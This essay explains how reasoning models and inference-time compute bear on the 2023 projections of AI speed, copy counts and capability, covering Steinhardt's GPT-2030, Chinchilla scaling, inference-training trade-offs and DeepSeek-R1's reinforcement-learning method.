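# How reasoning models and inference-time compute changed the assumptions of the 2023 AI capability projections

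## The 2023 projections and the arithmetic behind them

In 2022 and 2023, researchers published quantitative projections of AI systems around 2030 and in the years after. They estimated how capable the systems would be, how fast they would work, what resources they would need to run and how many copies could run at once. The projections covered large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and were based mainly on the amount of computation developers use to train them. From late 2024, developers began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing, often at great length, before they answer. Users can get a better answer from such a model by letting it use more computation on the question. These changes made it necessary to re-examine several assumptions behind the earlier projections, including some that the forecasters had had little reason to state.

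The projection with the most complete published arithmetic is *What will GPT-2030 look like?*, which Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, posted in June 2023, about three months after OpenAI released GPT-4. He argued that forecasters underestimate how fast machine learning will advance because they tend to take the best current system and add whatever improvements feel reasonable. He instead measured the past rate of progress and extended it, adjusting for foreseeable slowdowns and speedups. He projected that a hypothetical "GPT2030" would beat humans at coding, hacking and mathematics. It would work at about five times human speed, or 125 times for a buyer willing to pay more per unit of computation, and its developer would own enough computing power to do 1.8 million years of human work with it.

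### Tokens, forward passes and training compute

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. It generates them one at a time. For each new token, the computer carries out a forward pass, in which the text so far passes through a stack of layers to produce a prediction of the next token. Most of the work in a forward pass consists of multiplying numbers that represent the text by the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition, so a forward pass takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, so each token requires about 3.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP.

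That is the compute needed for inference, which means running a finished model. Training takes more compute per token. In pretraining, the first and (in 2023) by far the largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token of a very large body of text. Each token requires a forward pass and then a backward pass, which computes how every parameter should change and takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass. The total is 6 FLOP per parameter per token, or C ≈ 6ND, where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took roughly 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP.

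Under the formula, a developer can use the same amount of compute to train a large model on little text or a small one on a lot. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, looked for the best split by training more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the optimum in three ways and found each time that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate, each roughly as the square root of compute. Kaplan and colleagues had earlier recommended using ten times the compute to train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as much text. To test their rule, Hoffmann and colleagues used the same compute budget as Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size, on over four times as much text. Chinchilla clearly outperformed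 Gopher, and the scaling law is usually named after it.

This work produced a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter. GPT-3 had fewer than two, so it was badly undertrained by that standard, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also notes. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the original study, reports that other groups have since reproduced the finding that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. The best ratio seems to depend on the data, however, with higher-quality text needing fewer tokens per parameter.

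### How fast a model thinks

To compare a model's speed with a person's, Steinhardt needed a rate of human thought in words per minute. People speak at about 160 words per minute, read at about 300 and can follow speech at about 400. A study of inner speech that he cited put thinking at 380 words per minute when counting only the clipped fragments people think in, and at about 4,200 when expanding each fragment into a full sentence. Since most of these figures fell between 300 and 400, he used 380 words, or about 500 tokens, per minute.

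Every later result expressed in human terms depends on this number, because it defines the human-equivalent, the amount of model output that counts as matching one person's work over a stated time. If he had chosen the expanded figure, human thinking speed would be about 5,600 tokens a minute. GPT-4 would then have run at under a tenth of human speed, and every estimate of human-years of work would be eleven times smaller.

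To measure the models' speed, he and a colleague, Lev McKinney, ran a test in early April 2023. They had each model count up from 1, stopped it after a set number of tokens (from 100 to 1,900), and fitted a line to the times to separate the generation rate from the initial delay. GPT-4 produced 493 tokens a minute, almost exactly the human rate, and the smaller GPT-3.5-turbo produced 1,641. By the week of the post, GPT-4 had sped up to about 720.

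Steinhardt found no trend he could extrapolate with confidence. Larger models run more slowly, but improvements in hardware and software speed them up, and after more than ten hours with the data he was very uncertain which effect would be larger. His median forecast of five times human speed rested partly on a guess that increases beyond roughly that point would bring diminishing practical benefits. His range ran from half of human speed to twenty times. A reader of *What will GPT-2030 look like?* on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, pointed to measurements of a later GPT-4 version that ran at around 3,000 tokens a minute shortly after release and later settled at about 1,200. If human speed is 500 tokens a minute, those rates are six times and 2.4 times as fast.

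### The k-squared rule

The figure of 125 came from Steinhardt's claim that a buyer could pay more for faster copies. He wrote that if an operator accepts a k-fold loss in total output from the hardware, each copy can run k² times faster. He had derived this rule in an earlier post, *How fast can we perform a forward pass* (2022).

The derivation starts with the forward pass, a sequence of matrix multiplications, about two per layer, each of which needs the result of the one before. Extra hardware cannot reduce the number of sequential steps, but it can make each step faster by splitting the matrix into square blocks and giving each block to its own GPU, the type of chip that does most AI computation. A GPU reaches its full speed only if it has enough arithmetic to do for each number it fetches, which sets a minimum size for the block and for the batch, the group of requests processed together.

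If the operator goes below the minimum and makes both the batch and each side of the blocks k times smaller, each GPU has k³ times less arithmetic to do. It also spends much of its time waiting for data, so it works at only 1/k of its full rate, and the multiplication finishes k³/k = k² times sooner. Each GPU produces k times fewer tokens, so each token costs k times as much. With k = 5, the gain is 25-fold, and multiplying the forecast of five by 25 gives 125. In the 2023 post, he thought the scheme would work in theory for gains of at least 100-fold.

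The derivation leaves out latency, the delay each time chips exchange results, which does not shrink with the size of the blocks. He deliberately set it aside, noting that it would eventually become the bottleneck. His own figures suggest that this point was close. On a cluster of A100s, NVIDIA's leading chip for most of that period, he estimated that one multiplication would take 4 to 5 microseconds, of which about 1.5 were latency. Even infinitely fast arithmetic would therefore make it only about three times faster. Still, by this estimate a model like Chinchilla would take 0.7 milliseconds per token, already about 170 times human speed.

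No provider was selling anything like that. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) examines why companies don't serve models much faster if speed can quadruple each time utilization halves. Erdil attributes the limit to communication latency. After each multiplication, the GPUs have to combine their partial results, and the delay increases with the number of chips taking part, which grows roughly as the square root of the total number of chips. Adding GPUs therefore shortens the arithmetic but lengthens the communication. Past a certain number, each additional chip makes the model slower, so each model has a top speed on given hardware that more spending cannot raise.

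In the simplest version of his model, GPT-3's top speed on the H100, the successor to the A100, is 148 tokens a second, or about 18 times the speed of human thought, using 42 GPUs. GPT-4, whose architecture he took from an outside report, reaches 56 tokens a second, or about 7 times human speed, using 173 GPUs. A fuller version of the model, which includes a common technique where a small model drafts tokens and the large one checks several at once, raises GPT-4 to 106 tokens a second, or about 13 times human speed. He found that each new NVIDIA generation had raised the speed available at a fixed cost per token by only around 25%.

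Measurements on real hardware support this. SemiAnalysis' *Ultra high interactivity on NVIDIA* reports one configuration in which raising the speed for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens a second cut each GPU's output from about 5,900 tokens a second to 200. Output fell 30-fold for a tenfold gain in speed, whereas under the k-squared rule it should have fallen a little over threefold. The trade that Steinhardt described exists, and buyers can pay for speed, but at a much worse rate than he assumed. His basic forecast of five times human speed has held up better and even looks low, since 260 tokens a second is about 31 times the human rate he used.

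### How many copies can run

The estimate of copies is based on the fact that training a large model takes a great many chips, which the developer still has when training ends and can use to run the model. The training overhang is the amount of work a model could do if the compute that trained it were used to run it.

Dividing GPT-3's training compute of 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP by 3.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token gives about 9 × 10¹¹ tokens. A person thinking day and night at 500 tokens a minute would need some 3,400 years to think that many. Employees who work 2,000 hours a year would need more than four times as many working years.

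Training a model takes 6ND operations and generating a token takes 2N, so the compute used for training can generate 3D tokens, or three for every token in the training text, whatever the size of the model. For GPT-3, which trained on 300 billion tokens, that is 9 × 10¹¹ tokens. Forecasting the overhang for 2030 therefore means forecasting how much text the models of 2030 will train on, which the Chinchilla law can help estimate.

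Steinhardt first estimated training compute. *Projecting compute trends*, from the research institute Epoch AI, extended the historical trend of compute doubling every six months, but assumed that growth would slow gradually towards the pace of Moore's law. Its central estimate for the largest training run of 2030 was 4.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, though Epoch AI stressed that this was a naive extrapolation and not a considered prediction. The forecasting platform Metaculus had a lower estimate of 2.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for the start of 2031. Steinhardt took the geometric mean of the two, 10²⁸ FLOP, which is about 33,000 times what GPT-3 used.

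Under the Chinchilla law, training text grows as the square root of compute, so a 33,000-fold increase in compute raises the overhang about 180-fold, from 3,400 years to 620,000. Under the older rule of Kaplan and colleagues, which puts extra compute mostly into model size, the same increase would have raised it only about 14-fold.

A further factor of 4 corrects for the starting point, GPT-3, being too large for its compute budget. A model of the right size would have needed less compute to run and been trained on more text. The factor appears to come from comparing Gopher with Chinchilla. Applying the 20-to-1 rule to GPT-3's own budget gives a model of about 51 billion parameters, which is 3.4 times smaller, so 4 is slightly too high. The factor of 4 raises the estimate to 2.5 million years. As a check, applying the 20-to-1 rule directly to 10²⁸ FLOP gives an optimal model with about 9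 trillion parameters, trained on about 180 trillion tokens, and an overhang of 2.1 million years.

The last step accounts for the limited supply of text. One study Steinhardt used estimated that high-quality language data would run out by 2026. If such data were a hard limit, datasets and the overhang would each grow only eightfold by 2030, and the overhang would not reach the 180-fold estimate. He thought this too pessimistic, because developers would find ways to use poorer text or would generate their own. Generated text raises the estimate because each training token takes more compute. In the scheme he considered, a model writes 32 chains of thought (passages of intermediate reasoning) for each problem, and about five of them are good enough to train on. Each training update then takes as much compute as 8.4 forward passes instead of 3, and the overhang grows 300-fold.

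Between these bounds he chose growth of 12- to 200-fold, with 100 as the central value, and reported 1.8 million years with a range of 0.4 to 10 million. The published steps (4 × 3,400 × 100) actually give about 1.4 million, and 1.8 million would require growth of about 130-fold, but the discrepancy is trivial compared with the range. He put GPT-4 at about 130,000 years on the same scale.

He did not adjust for the now common practice of training small models on far more text than the Chinchilla ratio recommends. Developers do this because, as *Agentic Large Language Models* explains, the resulting models are cheap to run. The extra text raises the overhang, which is three times the training text. With the same training budget, a model half the optimal size can be trained on twice as much text, so it has twice the overhang.

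The number of copies that the overhang's years of work translate into depends on the length of the training run. The chips that trained the model need about as long to deliver that fixed quantity of work as they needed for training, if they run equally efficiently in both uses. Steinhardt assumed a run of at most 1.2 years, which gives 1.5 million copies at human speed. He added that even one million copies could gather some 2,500 years of experience in a day if they pooled what they learned. The most quoted line of his forecast, that GPT2030 could do its 1.8 million years of work in 2.4 months, needs more hardware because it requires 1.8 million copies at five times human speed. A cluster can support them only if it could repeat the whole training run in 2.4 months. A cluster that takes 1.2 years to train the model can support about 300,000 copies at that speed.

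### Two larger estimates

Other forecasters had arrived at far higher numbers. Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, argued that AI systems with only human-level abilities could rival humanity through their numbers. He used Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, known as *Bio Anchors*, which estimated the compute needed for transformative AI partly from the computing power of the human brain. From its range of estimates, he took 10³⁰ FLOP to train and 10¹⁴ FLOP per second to run a system that could do more or less any intellectual task a human can. The compute used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, which is equivalent to running several hundred million copies for a year each.

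Three weeks after Steinhardt's post, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) published Davidson's (2023) *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a long report on how quickly AI might go from automating a fifth of all cognitive tasks to automating all of them. Davidson estimated that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do practically all cognitive work as well as a professional, would take 10³⁶ FLOP to train and 10¹⁶ FLOP per second to run. Both figures assume 2020 algorithms, and he expected a real training run to need fewer operations because algorithms would improve. On these figures, the compute used for training would be enough to run one AGI for about 3 trillion years. With some further assumptions, he concluded that developers could run around 10 trillion AGIs by the time they had trained the first.

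| Estimate | Training compute (FLOP) | Running cost of one human-speed copy (FLOP per second) | Human-years of work from one training budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, by Steinhardt's method | 3.1 × 10²³ | 3 × 10¹² | 3,400 |
| Steinhardt, for 2030 | 10²⁸ | 1.8 × 10¹⁴ (implied) | 1.8 million |
| Karnofsky, after Cotra | 10³⁰ | 10¹⁴ | 300 million |
| Davidson | 10³⁶ (2020 algorithms) | 10¹⁶ (2020 algorithms) | about 3 trillion |

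Steinhardt knew that his number was lower than Cotra's and Davidson's, and guessed that the main reason was his allowance for the shortage of text. But that allowance only lowered his number from 2.5 million to 1.8 million, too little to explain most of the difference. The table suggests two other reasons. The first is the size of the training run. Karnofsky's is a hundred times larger than Steinhardt's, while the compute needed to run a copy is nearly the same, so training compute accounts for almost all of the gap between their numbers. The second is that the forecasters were describing different events. Steinhardt asked what would exist in 2030, regardless of its abilities. Karnofsky and Davidson asked how many copies could run once a system matched human workers, which Davidson's best guesses placed in the 2040s.

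The other reason is how the estimates relate the compute needed to train a model to the compute needed to run it. Steinhardt linked the two with the Chinchilla law, under which a hundred times more training compute means a model ten times larger, and each copy takes ten times more compute to run. He applied this to the *Bio Anchors* figure (which he gives as 100 million copies) and found that a training run of 10³⁰ FLOP should yield about 18 million years. Karnofsky and Davidson estimated the compute needed to run a copy separately, using the human brain as a guide, so in their calculations it did not rise with the training requirement. The square-root rule would raise Steinhardt's estimate to 18 billion years at 10³⁶ FLOP, still well short of 3 trillion.

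It is hard to say which treatment was better. The Chinchilla law was based on experiments, though on models that used many thousands of times less compute than any of these. Brain-based estimates were more directly connected to human-level work but were uncertain by orders of magnitude. More important here, all three forecasters divided training compute by the compute needed to run one human-equivalent worker, and treated the latter as a single number.

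### What the calculations held fixed

In all of these projections, capability depended on training compute. Davidson was the most explicit about this. His framework assumes that some amount of compute would have been enough to train AGI with 2020 methods, and that algorithmic progress only lowers that amount. Steinhardt based his capability forecasts on benchmark trends, but he also treated a model's ability as fixed when training ends, and he expected new abilities to come from larger models and better data. In his forecast, running more copies of GPT2030, or running it for longer, would get more work done but wouldn't make the model more capable. Davidson made one exception, allowing extra thinking time to replace some of the training compute.

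A second assumption was that a minute of human work corresponds to a fixed number of tokens. Steinhardt recognized that this match was loose. He wrote that models were wordy, so each of their words accomplished less than a person's, and that it was unclear whether training could ever make them as terse as human thought. On the other hand, some of their output, such as code or an argument with references, would take a person much longer to write than to think. He also suspected that 1.5 or even 2 tokens per word was more realistic than 1.33. These corrections would adjust the fixed number, but he had no reason in 2023 to treat it as something a developer might deliberately raise a hundredfold to get better answers.

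In Steinhardt's projection, the training cluster set a minimum for the number of copies a developer could run. He called his estimate somewhat conservative because a company could always buy more chips, and he thought a determined one might run ten times as many copies. Amodei makes a similar argument in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He expects that the resources used to train a powerful model will be able to run millions of instances of it at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and he notes that this fits the cluster sizes projected for about 2027. But the minimum rises only if training runs grow, because a developer that gets a better model from a run of the same size has no additional chips to run it on.

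Finally, in the projections every task used about the same compute for each minute of human work it replaced. A forward pass uses 2 FLOP per parameter whether the next token is trivial or completes a proof, so with a fixed number of tokens per minute, the compute for a task depends only on how long it would take a person. This made it possible to use "a copy" as a unit. Steinhardt's post did discuss long stretches of reasoning, but as a question of reliability. He observed that models of the time could write a few thousand tokens of reasoning before they got stuck, equivalent to several minutes of thought on his scale. He guessed that GPT2030 would manage several human-equivalent days before someone had to reset or redirect it.

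None of the forecasters assumed that the price of a token would stay the same. In Davidson's model, the amount of computation a dollar buys doubles about every three years at first and faster later, and better algorithms multiply the gain. Epoch AI used scenarios in which the cost of computation falls tenfold in 4, 7 or 12 years. Steinhardt expected both chips and software to improve, and under his square-root rule each token from a larger model takes more FLOP. The fall in token prices since 2023 is therefore not evidence against the projections.

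The 2023 projections held the number of tokens per unit of work constant. In their terms, the cost of a task is the product of four factors: the minutes a person would need, the tokens per human minute, the FLOP per token and the price of a FLOP. The forecasters let the last two vary and considered them carefully. Steinhardt's calculation fixed the tokens per human minute at 500, and the other two included it in a fixed running cost. Yet the results are as sensitive to this number as to anything else. If a model needs 5,000 tokens to do what a person does in a minute, the 1.8 million years become 180,000, and a model that generates text at five times the speed of human thought works at half the speed of a human.

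## What forecasters in 2023 already knew about spending compute at run time

When the 2023 projections appeared, researchers had known for at least two years that a developer can improve a model's performance by using more compute when it runs, as well as when it trains. In 2021, Andy Jones studied the trade-off between the two in programs that play board games, which can search further ahead with more compute per move. By mid-2023, other researchers had estimated this trade-off for language models, and Davidson had included it in his forecasting model. The estimates of how many copies of a model could run still assumed that each copy would use a fixed amount of compute per minute of human work.

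### The exchange rates

Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) gave the fullest account at the time of the trade between training and inference compute in *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference*, which Epoch AI published the month after Steinhardt's post. They compared several techniques to see how far a developer could raise one kind of compute and lower the other without changing a system's performance. They counted a trade as efficient only while its marginal rate stayed better than 6 to 1.

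Overtraining and pruning use more compute in training so that each forward pass at inference takes fewer operations. Overtraining means training a smaller model on more text than the Chinchilla ratio recommends, and pruning means deleting parameters that contribute little to a trained model.

The other techniques use more compute at inference so that less is needed for training. With repeated sampling, the model writes many answers and a check selects the best one. Monte Carlo tree search, common in game-playing programs, explores possible continuations and concentrates on the promising ones. Chain of thought adds reasoning tokens to each answer.

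| Technique | Largest efficient change in training compute | Matching change in inference compute |
|---|---|---|
| Overtraining | 16-fold | 5-fold |
| Pruning | about 10-fold | about 10-fold |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 40-fold | 40-fold |
| Repeated sampling, answers expensive to check | 10-fold | 28-fold |
| Repeated sampling, answers cheap to check | 1,000-fold | 1,000,000-fold |
| Chain of thought | no estimate | no estimate |

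As a rule of thumb, each technique could cut either training or inference compute by a factor of ten in exchange for increasing the other by somewhat more than a factor of ten. According to Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, a later essay that draws on this work and on Jones's, ten times more inference compute on a task often helps as much as three to ten times more pretraining compute.

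Each of these trades between training and inference compute has a limit. Tree search abruptly stops helping as a program approaches perfect play, because there is nothing left to gain. Combining techniques extends the range, but techniques that work by the same mechanism interfere with each other, as overtraining and pruning do, since both shrink the model. Villalobos and Atkinson put the practical limit for combinations at a factor of 100 to 1,000. Leaving aside better algorithms, the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4 was roughly a factor of 100 in training compute. They concluded that, on some tasks, a user of GPT-4 with enough inference compute should be able to match a model larger than any then in existence.

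The main exception was tasks with answers that a computer can check with little compute. If a program has to pass automatic tests, or a proof has to satisfy a proof checker, the model can keep trying until something works, and a million times more inference compute can replace a thousand times more training. Villalobos and Atkinson doubted that many economically important tasks were like this, though they mentioned hacking and chip design as possibilities. They considered only how such checks help a finished model. Developers later used them as a training signal for reasoning models, which made them far more important.

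They gave a figure for every technique in the comparison except chain of thought, which later did the most to change the projections. The figure is missing because, in the systems of the time, a model either used chain of thought or did not, and nobody had a way to set the amount of reasoning and plot performance against it.

A later test suggests that the rule of thumb also holds for longer reasoning. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* compares models on GPQA-diamond, a set of difficult science questions. To score 70%, one model needed about 111,000 inference tokens, while a smaller one trained with a tenth of the compute needed 1.6 million. MIRI gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but these token counts differ by a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude. Both figures fall within the range that Villalobos and Atkinson expected. The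 token counts overstate the difference in compute, because a smaller model uses fewer operations per token. If the two models followed the Chinchilla law, the smaller one would have needed only four or five times as many inference FLOP.

### Why the public saw the cheap versions

Villalobos and Atkinson also estimated that, for models already on sale, a year of inference could use about ten times as much compute as training. If 300 million people each send a model one query a day, and each query takes 1,000 tokens, the model performs about 110 trillion forward passes in a year. Training a model the size of GPT-3 on the optimal amount of text takes the equivalent of about 10 trillion.

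A company with a bill like that has a strong reason to make each answer cheap. They noted that OpenAI limited even paying customers' use of GPT-4 in July 2023, which suggested that it was short of inference capacity. They expected widely deployed models to be near the low-inference end of each tradeoff, and thought developers would also have substantially more capable versions that were too expensive to offer at scale. A developer could use such a version internally or sell it to a few customers. Regulators and anyone else who judged a developer's abilities by its public product would then underestimate them. Their argument rested on incentives, and they had no direct evidence of what the companies were running in private.

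If a developer can trade training compute for inference compute, it can also look for the mix that uses the least total compute. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* gives the example of a company that uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference. If training with ten times as much compute lets the company use a tenth as much for inference at the same quality, its total falls from 101 units to 20.

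The same reasoning gives a general rule. Let T be training compute and I inference compute, and suppose that multiplying T by 10^β allows the company to divide I by 10^α. At the mix that minimizes total compute, a small shift in either direction leaves the total unchanged, so αI = βT. Training should then take a share α/(α + β) of the budget and inference the rest. If α and β are equal, so are the shares. If a tenfold increase in training cuts inference a hundredfold, training should get two thirds. One share would be ten times the other only if α and β differed by a factor of ten, and the measured values are nowhere near that far apart.

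OpenAI's numbers seemed to fit this result. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that the company generated about 100 billion tokens a day, or roughly 36 trillion a year. Training on 10 trillion tokens, then a typical amount, takes as much compute as generating 30 trillion. Epoch AI warned that the result would not hold if companies ran out of known ways to save inference compute and demand kept growing.

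A developer that follows the rule spends about one training budget on inference, the same amount of compute that the training overhang measures. The rule covers only the total, which the developer can divide among many copies that answer briefly or far fewer that reason at length. The 2023 projections in effect assumed one of these divisions in advance.

### Many mediocre thinkers

In *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* (2023), published a few weeks before Steinhardt's post, Lukas Finnveden argued that the first AI systems to match human researchers would do so through sheer quantity of thought.

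His argument starts with the overhang, which is 60p tokens for a model with p parameters trained on 20 tokens per parameter. If training lasts N seconds, the same chips can then generate 60p/N tokens a second, so the developer of a larger model has more capacity to run it. The developer of a small model has less, but training it uses only a small part of the world's chips, and the rest could run it too. Total capacity is therefore lowest when training uses all the chips that the world would be willing to use for such a system.

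Finnveden estimated that the world's GPUs and TPUs (Google's AI chips) could perform 4 × 10²¹ FLOP per second and assumed that a quarter of this would be available. Running at half their rated speed, those chips could train a model of about 11 trillion parameters in a year and then use it to generate about 23 million tokens a second. At Steinhardt's rate of 500 tokens a minute per person, that matches the thinking of 2.8 million people. Steinhardt's own figure of 1.8 million human-years of work, spread over a training run of 1.2 years, equals the work of 1.5 million people. The two results are close because both calculations rest on the Chinchilla law and on training runs of similar size.

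Finnveden, however, inferred from this number that when AI systems first match human research output, each token will be worth much less than a second of a researcher's time. The world has far fewer than 23 million AI researchers, so if a token were worth a full second, AI systems would already be doing many times more research than people.

The size of the gap depends on the number of researchers. If 50,000 were all working at once and the systems' whole capacity were devoted to their field, the systems would match them while using about 460 tokens for each second of human work. Steinhardt's fixed conversion is about 8 tokens per second, which on these assumptions would be too low by a factor of more than fifty at the point that interested forecasters most. A factor of fifty is well within the range over which Villalobos and Atkinson thought inference compute could make up for training.

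Finnveden described how a collection of weaker systems could compensate for their lower ability. Each might reason for much longer than a skilled person would need, divide a problem into small parts for other copies, or produce a huge number of solutions and keep the best. He added that if most of this was hidden, a user might "just perceive it as a single super-smart AI". A reader of his post later pointed to a leading system on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, which used a median of 2.6 million tokens per repair. If a person thinks at 500 tokens a minute, that equals about 87 hours of human thought, though the count may include text that the system only read.

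The argument assumes that models will keep needing about as much training data as they did in 2023, because a model that learned from far less text would leave a smaller overhang. Finnveden acknowledged that the assumed quarter of the world's chips was probably too high, since many GPUs lack the memory to run such a large model. He also thought AI might instead automate research one task at a time, with each system strong in some areas and useless in others.

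The most important assumption is that more run-time compute can substitute for a more capable model. If it cannot, people will keep doing most AI research until a model is good enough, and running many copies of that model will then put AI far ahead of people almost at once. The exchange rates between run-time and training compute suggest that substitution works over a limited range, and works best where answers are easy to check, which is not the case in much of research.

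Finnveden also considered whether developers would train a long reasoning process as a whole, rewarding it for the final result. He thought they might do little of this because such processes are expensive to run. From late 2024, training of this kind produced reasoning models.

### Davidson's allowance for longer thinking

Davidson released a draft of his report in January 2023, and it already included the trade between training compute and run-time compute, according to *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten. He cited Jones's work and an OpenAI result in which letting a model generate 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and select the best improved its performance as much as making it 30 times larger. A developer might therefore reach AGI-level performance with a training run one-tenth the required size if it gave the model a hundred times as long to think.

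The 10 trillion copies in Davidson's forecast made this look easy, since only tens of thousands of people worked on the software of leading AI systems. He expected that long before developers trained the first AGI, they would have far more compute for running models than they needed to replace those people. In his example, the developer completes a training run of 10³⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of what AGI requires, and has enough compute to run 100 billion AGIs. By letting the weaker model think for longer, the developer might get the output of one billion AGIs.

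He capped how far run-time compute could substitute for training compute, guessing that longer thinking could shrink the training run needed for full automation by a factor of 10 to 1,000, and possibly more. Including this substitution brought his best-guess date, one of the headline numbers of 2023, forward by about five years. In an accompanying post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he named chain of thought, repeated sampling and tree search as existing ways to make the substitution, and expected researchers to find others. The cap came last on his list of the seven parameters that most affected the speed of the transition.

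In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, he set aside the cost of running AI to perform a task, because he calculated that an operator could already run a system with the computing power of a human brain for about $10 an hour. He expected AI to be cheaper than human labour at any task almost as soon as it could do it. In a footnote, he allowed that the first system able to do a valuable task might be very expensive to run, with the price falling later.

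His own figures show why he was confident. He assumed that an AGI would take 10³⁶ FLOP to train and 10¹⁶ FLOP per second to run, or about 7 × 10²² FLOP for a working year of 2,000 hours. Even if it had to think a thousand times longer than he assumed, the training compute would be enough for ten billion copies to each do a year's work. Steinhardt's projection had much less room, because the same thousandfold increase would reduce his 1.8 million human-years to 1,800.

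### Why the estimates of copies left it out

Spending more compute at run time instead of in training seemed to give developers only a limited head start. If combining techniques was worth a factor of 100 in training compute, and training compute doubled every six months, a developer could get the same improvement by waiting a little over three years. In a forecast for 2030, a gain of that size could be hard to distinguish from the uncertainty about training compute. The two estimates Steinhardt averaged already differed by a factor of twenty.

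A company serving hundreds of millions of people also had a commercial incentive to keep answers short and cheap, so a forecaster estimating how many copies of a model would be running had reason to count the cheap versions. Villalobos and Atkinson expected the expensive versions to remain rare, and few customers in 2023 had a task worth paying a hundred times the normal price for.

Longer reasoning also seemed to offer little with the models available in 2023. Steinhardt had observed that they got stuck after a few thousand tokens, so forecasters had no reason to expect a better answer from ten times as many.

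Steinhardt's estimate counted extra reasoning during training, as part of his allowance for text that models generate themselves. That reasoning enlarges the training overhang and so increases the number of copies that can run. Extra reasoning at run time reduces that number, because each task uses more of the overhang, but his estimate left this effect out.

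## How models learned to reason at length, September 2024 to January 2025

Language models began to make good use of longer reasoning with o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, released in an early version on 12 September 2024. OpenAI had trained it to use a long chain of thought through reinforcement learning, in which a system makes many attempts at a task, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high one. OpenAI published o1's results but little about its training. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, with a detailed account of its method.

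### Training on answers that a program can check

In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model that had only been pretrained. It has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion of them for each token, and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. For the next stage of training, the team collected questions with answers that a program could check: mathematics problems with a definite result, programming problems with test cases, multiple-choice science questions and logic puzzles. A training signal from such an automatic check is called a verifiable reward.

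In each training step, the model answered 32 questions 16 times each, writing its reasoning and then its final answer between set markers. A program gave one reward for a correct answer and another for following the format. The training algorithm then compared the 16 answers to each question and adjusted the model's parameters to make the better ones more likely and the worse ones less likely.

The comparison uses a quantity called the advantage. If the answers to a question earn rewards r₁ to r₁₆, the advantage of answer i is

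Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and get a reward of 1, while the other 12 get 0 (ignoring the format reward), the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct answer then has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or +1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. If only one answer is correct, its advantage is +3.87, so a rare success has a large effect on the model. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question.

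The method therefore needs questions that the model can already sometimes solve, and that ability has to come from pretraining. Guo and colleagues point out that the base model had been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code. Its training data also included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models, and it may have learned some reasoning from them indirectly.

To update the model, the algorithm divides each answer's probability under the new parameters by its probability under the old ones, then multiplies the result by the advantage. It then adjusts the parameters to make the average of these products as large as possible. Two limits keep the model from changing too fast. Moving an answer's probability beyond a set range does not raise the average any further, and a penalty grows as the model diverges from a reference copy, which the team replaced every 400 steps.

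DeepSeek calls this algorithm Group Relative Policy Optimization. The more common alternative, Proximal Policy Optimization, needs a second network, usually about as large as the model, to predict the final reward from a half-written answer. This is especially hard for long reasoning, since the model may later reverse what it has written. The older algorithm also applies its drift penalty token by token, which may discourage long answers. DeepSeek's algorithm assigns one advantage to the whole answer, including any wrong turns. Nobody shows the model how to reason or grades its intermediate steps.

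Finnveden had expected the expense to discourage this kind of training, but it was modest for DeepSeek. Over 10,400 steps, the model generated about 5.3 million answers, with a limit of 32,768 tokens each for the first 8,200 steps and 65,536 after that. Even if every answer had reached its limit, the total would have been about 210 billion tokens, or 1.4% of the pretraining text.

### Longer answers and higher scores

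The team named the result R1-Zero and tested it throughout training on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult high-school competition with numerical answers. According to the January 2026 revision of their paper, R1-Zero's accuracy with a single answer per problem rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Using the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised its accuracy to 86.7%. Both 77.9% and 86.7% are well above the average score for human contestants.

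Over the same period, the average answer grew steadily longer, reaching hundreds to thousands of tokens per problem, although no part of the reward depended on length. The longer answers contained more checking, more second attempts and more alternative approaches, and at one point in training the word "wait" suddenly became much more common. Accuracy and length both jumped at step 8,200, when the team doubled the length limit. Because accuracy and length rose together, these results alone do not show how much of the gain came from the extra length.

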